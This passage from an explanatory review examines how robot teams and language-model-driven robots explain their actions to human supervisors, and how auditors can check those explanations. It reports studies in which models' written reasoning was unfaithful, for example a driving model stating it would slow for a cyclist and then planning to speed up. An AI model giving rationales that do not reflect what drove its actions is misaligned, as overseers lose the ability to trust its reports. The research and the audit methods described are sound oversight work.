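The error then spreads to green, which stays at the beam because it expects red and repeats the mistake when it explains why it stayed. Orange may also seem to confirm the mistake, since it will reach the same conclusion if it runs the same planner and last saw blue at about the same time. A supervisor who started from even odds and treated the two messages as independent reports, each right 80 per cent of the time, would become about 94 per cent sure. The supervisor should be only about 80 per cent sure, because the second report adds almost no information.

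The best available remedy is for the robot to state the source, age and confidence of its belief. For example, green could say, "Blue may be fetching red. I am guessing this from where I last saw it, six minutes ago, and it could have broken down." The age should be that of the oldest sighting behind the guess. Otherwise, a conclusion that green computed a second ago from old sightings will look fresh. As in Wright's convoy study, stating the age could make the reason less useful unless the supervisor can also check something, such as blue's last known position on the map.

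A guess can also have an expiry time. Suppose green estimates an 80 per cent chance that blue is fetching red, and the only alternative is that blue has broken down. If a working blue has a 10 per cent chance of taking longer than 240 seconds, green's estimate falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.20), or about 29 per cent, if blue is still absent after 240 seconds. The control station should then withdraw the explanation and mark blue as missing.

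Where a radio link exists, a heartbeat (a short, regular signal that a robot is still working) could reveal the breakdown sooner. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, include heartbeats among the messages that connected factory robots would exchange, and warn that robots without timely messages act on outdated information. A missing heartbeat is harder to interpret in a damaged building, because a thick wall may block the signal while blue is working normally.

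### Plausible reasons that did not cause the behaviour

A faithful explanation states the factors that actually produced the behaviour. Green stayed at the beam because it believed blue was fetching red, so an explanation that cites this belief can be faithful even though the belief was false. An explanation can also be unfaithful when every fact in it is true, if none of those facts caused the action.

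Suppose blue is controlled by a neural network trained on examples instead of a planner with stored beliefs. Blue turns because the dusty corridor resembles scenes in which the robots in its training examples turned. A language model prompted for a reason uses the map to generate the explanation that red would arrive last. That may be true, but it won't help the supervisor predict what blue will do in the next dusty corridor.

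*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a fluent rationale shows only that a model can write rationales, not what led to its decision. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found signs of after-the-fact reasoning in leading language models, though the models were answering questions, not controlling robots.

Some newer robots write out their reasoning before they move. They use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The written reasoning may not guide the movement, so researchers have begun to test whether it does.

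#### Checking whether the words fit the action

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tested models that plan a car's path. Each model described the scene, gave a justification, named a decision such as yielding, and then produced a path. Another AI model, Gemini, checked five links between these stages. Its judgements had matched those of most human annotators on 87 to 95 per cent of examples, depending on the link.

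On about 20,000 driving scenes, the six versions tested passed all five checks 25 to 61 per cent of the time. The decision matched the justification at least 95 per cent of the time in every version, but the path matched it only 38 to 71 per cent of the time. Someone who read only the text would therefore have missed most of the problem, because the text was much more consistent with itself than with the car's movement.

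The researchers also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. In one, a model stated that it should slow down for a cyclist and then planned to speed up. The reasoning and the path both responded properly to the hazard in only three scenes (4.5 per cent) for three of the four models, and in five (7.6 per cent) for the fourth, which was trained to keep its reasoning consistent. The fourth model's reasoning recognised the hazard in 18.2 per cent of scenes and its path responded in 31.8 per cent, so both would have happened together in about 5.8 per cent by chance. None of the models had trained on AI-generated images, which probably lowered all the scores.

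An explanation could pass all these checks and still be unfaithful. Foutter and colleagues point out that a model could write a perfectly consistent account but compute its path in a different way from the one it describes.

#### Changing the words to see whether the action changes

A stronger test is to alter the robot's reasoning and observe what it does. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, using a simulated robot arm and ten tabletop tasks, such as turning on a stove. They ran 600 trials in each of four conditions.

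In one condition, the researchers gave the robot a correct instruction but replaced the objects named in its reasoning, for example changing "stove" to "cream cheese box". Its success rate fell by 20.8 percentage points. In another, they gave it an instruction that named the wrong object but supplied the reasoning it would have written for the correct instruction. Its success rate was 47.8 points higher than when both the instruction and the reasoning were wrong, but still 38.0 points below normal.

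The reasoning text influenced the arm, since correct reasoning recovered about 56 per cent of the success lost to the wrong instruction, but it only partly determined what the arm did. The figures imply that normal success was at least 85.8 per cent, so the robot must have completed the original task in at least 65 per cent of trials while its reasoning named the wrong objects. In those trials, a supervisor reading the reasoning would have expected the robot to reach for something else.

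According to *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), this model's actions respond to the objects named in its reasoning but not to the order of the steps or to spatial terms. A supervisor might therefore learn something about the robot's actions from "I am fetching red" but nothing from "first I will go round behind it".

These experiments covered a car and a single robot arm. Their methods could be used to test a team's explanations, but their results don't provide an estimate of how often those explanations would be unfaithful.

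#### When a separate program writes the story

A language model can also explain a robot's behavior using only observations of what the robot did. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, with a simulated medic and engineer searching for victims. Some of the engineer's moves fitted either of two strategies, clearing rubble as soon as it appeared or exploring every room first.

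In 20 cases, the agents were exploring first, but their move also fitted a strategy of rescuing people immediately. GPT-4 never identified the strategy correctly, even with examples of the agents' past behaviour, and instead described them as attempting a rescue. It was right in 90 per cent of cases when it also received a "decision path", the list of rules that led to the move in a decision tree trained to imitate the agent. A newer model might do better, but no model could distinguish the two strategies from a single move that fits both.

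In a study with 29 people, explanations based on paths through a decision tree helped participants predict an agent's next move. However, the researchers found no significant link between the facts that were invented and those participants flagged. Some participants even preferred explanations they knew did not match the agent's strategy, because those explanations could have been true of another agent. A supervisor's approval is therefore a poor test of whether an explanation is faithful to the agent's strategy. The decision tree can also be misleading, because it copies what the agent does and may reach the same action for different reasons.

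#### Keeping the explanation close to the cause

One remedy is to let the language model reword facts from the robot's records without adding any. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) describes a system that made 153 pairwise comparisons among 18 runs of an inspection task. The language model cut the most detailed accounts from an average of 1,789 words to 132.

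The researchers used a score that counts shared words and ignores their order to check that the short version kept the original meaning. That score would treat "red is slower than green" and "green is slower than red" as identical, so a safer system would also compare each claim in the short version with the record it came from. The accounts covered each run's cost, duration and number of tasks. For blue, the records would also have to include the beliefs behind the turn.

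The method in *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the robot's action to fit its stated plan. The robot writes a plan, generates several possible movements and simulates each one. A model that can interpret images then picks the movement whose outcome best matches the plan. This improved performance by up to 15 per cent over earlier methods on tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways. The method would make the statement "I am fetching red" more likely to come true, but it can't show that red's delay was why the robot went.

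The message can also include a reason for doubt. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of answers people judged correct that were wrong. People accepted more of a language model's answers when they saw its reasoning or a later explanation, but false trust was lowest when the explanation gave the merits and drawbacks of the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites other work in which explanations made wrong predictions look right. Blue could add, "This is only worth doing if red is still in the far wing," which would give the supervisor a way to find the mistake.

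### Patterns that no robot intended

Even when every robot gives a true and faithful reason, the supervisor may not learn why the team is behaving as it is. Suppose six robots follow Reasoner and Bezzo's exploration rule and head away from their teammates. They could spread out along the outer walls and leave the central hall until last. If the supervisor asks why no robot is searching the hall, each can only answer that it is moving away from the others, because none of them decided to avoid the hall.

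This is the normal situation in a swarm, where the group's behaviour emerges from many local interactions. Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn, in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, asked 26 swarm experts about a group of drones searching for survivors after a hurricane. The experts had to explain why the swarm had suddenly stopped, or had missed some casualties, and list the questions they would ask to find the fault. The researchers sorted the answers into six categories:

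| Subject | Times it appeared in explanations | Times it appeared in questions |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus between robots | 24 | 18 |
| Path planning | 22 | 14 |
| Communication | 19 | 6 |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 |
| Scheduling | 14 | 8 |
| Architecture and design | 5 | 6 |

Consensus was both the topic experts asked about most and the cause they blamed most. One expert wanted to know how many robots had detected the casualties, which they could not learn from any single robot's reason. The experts also blamed communication and hardware about three times as often as they asked about them, so a system that only answers questions might leave out two of the most likely causes of a failure.

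The experts were imagining failures, and nobody tested whether such explanations help. The survey also excluded teams whose robots have explicit plans of their own, so it applies only partly to blue's team. Still, it suggests that a control station needs some group-level explanations, such as "The search rule sends robots outwards, so the hall comes last." An engineer could check that claim by simulating the search with a different rule and seeing whether the gap disappears.

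### Beliefs that the robots do not have

A supervisor can also read too much into an accurate message. In an experiment reported in Thellman and de Graaf's *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, 155 people watched a video in which a person tried to trick a humanoid robot called Pepper by moving a ball from under one cup to another while the robot looked away. Nineteen per cent of viewers attributed Pepper's behaviour to a belief that the person was deceiving it. This is a second-order belief, which the researchers argue robots generally cannot form.

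People who mistakenly attributed this belief to Pepper were less willing to accept unfair offers from it in a later negotiation task.

Reasoner and Bezzo's robots do hold some second-order beliefs about one another, which may make the error more likely. Blue has no estimate of what the supervisor expects, but a supervisor who reads "red does not expect me" might assume that it does, and so fail to warn blue about a locked door.

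Thellman and de Graaf recommend that robots explain themselves in terms of beliefs and desires, because people already interpret behaviour that way. This wording could also lead people to think a robot has a fuller mind than it does. A reasonable compromise is to keep the wording in messages but teach supervisors during training exactly what the robots track: positions, which robots have found the task, and a short list of behaviours. Nobody has tested whether this works for robot teams.

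### Reasons that arrive too late

Suppose blue loses contact with the supervisor as it sets off on its 160-second round trip to fetch red. It meets red after about 80 seconds but regains contact only after 100, so its message arrives when red has already changed course. The explanation may be accurate, but it comes too late for the supervisor to intervene.

One of the experts surveyed by Naiseh and colleagues suggested not showing explanations that no longer match the swarm's current state. This would prevent some mistakes, but the supervisor would still wonder about the turn. A better approach would be to date the message and add what can still change: "I left to fetch red 100 seconds ago. Red is on its way, and I am following."

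Blue could also give a conditional reason before it goes out of range, such as "If I find the beam, I may fetch whoever would arrive last." The station can display this when contact drops, and the supervisor can object in advance. This statement doesn't show whether blue has found anything, so the station must not present it as a report of what has happened.

Blue could also drive back into range and report before it acts. Suppose this adds 20 seconds and a mistaken fetch would waste 300. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the supervisor would catch a mistake, reporting first saves 15 seconds on average, which is less than the delay, but at 10 per cent it saves 30 seconds and is worth doing.

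### Understanding through interaction

All these remedies assume that a supervisor understands a robot by learning what it believes and intends. In *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, Jung (2026) argues that robotics relies too heavily on this idea and attributes three assumptions to it. The inside-out assumption is that hidden states cause behaviour and give it meaning. The mentalizing assumption is that observers understand behaviour by inferring those states. The sufficiency assumption is that the behaviour and its context contain everything an observer needs.

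Drawing on studies of conversation, Jung argues that people establish what an action means mostly by responding to each other. A raised hand, for example, becomes a greeting when somebody takes it as one. A robot should therefore treat the meaning of its action as a hypothesis, watch how people respond and repair any misunderstanding. On this view, a one-line reason from blue only begins the explanation, and the supervisor comes to understand it through what follows, such as a question or a correction.

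This is a good argument against treating an explanation as finished once the robot has sent it. It also supports letting the supervisor correct the robot, as Besch and colleagues' system does. But Jung's essay reports no experiment, and much of its argument concerns people and robots that can respond to each other from moment to moment. A supervisor overseeing several robots over a limited radio link has little opportunity for that.

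Mentalists reply that robots should explain their hidden states. Thellman and de Graaf, writing before Jung, cite research showing that people use beliefs and desires to explain robots whether or not anyone encourages them to. If a robot does not supply the right belief, its supervisor will probably supply a wrong one. Blue's estimate that red would arrive last is also a number in its memory, and it produced the turn, so reporting it does not involve the guesswork of judging a stranger's state of mind.

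Jung also cites language models as evidence that a machine can respond sensibly without inferring mental states. Even if that is right, a supervisor may still need to know what blue found to judge blue's turn.

The two positions overlap more than they seem to. Jung objects mainly to using theory of mind as the foundation for all social behaviour in robots, and does not reject theory of mind itself. Blue's fetch already combines prediction with interaction, since blue tries again if red goes the wrong way. Blue could explain itself in a similar way, by giving a short reason drawn from its records and letting the supervisor query or correct it.

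### Checks that a supervisor or auditor could run

The simplest check is to compare the stated reason with the robot's log. For blue's message, the log should show that blue recorded the beam and estimated red's arrival before it turned. If the program produced the reason only afterwards, the auditor should treat it as a reconstruction. This check catches invented facts, but green's report about blue would pass it, because green's log contains the same false belief. To catch that error, the auditor needs blue's log too, which may not be available until someone recovers the robot.

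#### Removing the cited belief

An auditor can also delete or change the belief and rerun the decision, as a robot might when choosing what to say. If the robot would still act the same way, that belief probably wasn't the reason. But deleting one belief can mislead when two beliefs would each have been enough. If a robot returns to base both because its battery is low and because the mission is over, removing either belief alone changes nothing, so the auditor would have to remove both.

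*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) uses this idea to test explanations. Its robot used a behaviour tree, a branching set of checks and actions, to lead a simulated person through a memory exercise. The researchers changed one fact about the person, such as how frustrated they were, and found the first point where the robot behaved differently. They asked for an explanation and counted it correct if it included the changed fact.

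A program that searched for changes that would have altered the decision passed in all 196 runs where the robot's behaviour differed. Two language models given the same information passed between 6 and 53 per cent of the time, depending on model and prompt. With one prompt, the smaller model cited something that did not exist in 188 of its 190 usable explanations.

The comparison favors the search, which returned about ten reasons on average and as many as 37, whereas one of the two prompts allowed the language models only one. Both models were also small enough to run on a single computer. The search used the simulation's own rules and assumed no randomness, so a real robot would be harder to explain. The test is still useful because an auditor knows the right answer in advance and can apply the test to any program that writes explanations. With a learned controller, the auditor would change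 the camera image or the written reasoning, as in the driving and tabletop experiments.

#### Sampling full plans

Short explanations leave out most of the plan, so someone should sometimes read the full plan. Checking a random sample of re-planning reports after the mission avoids distracting the supervisor during it. If 10 per cent of explanations were wrong, a sample of 20 would contain at least one error about 88 per cent of the time. An auditor who found no errors in a sample of 29 could be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate was below 10 per cent, provided that the check catches every error in the sample.

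The sample should come from all the robots' plans, including those that produced no message. A robot with a broken sensor could drive past the beam and stay on its route, and no explanation would alert the supervisor.
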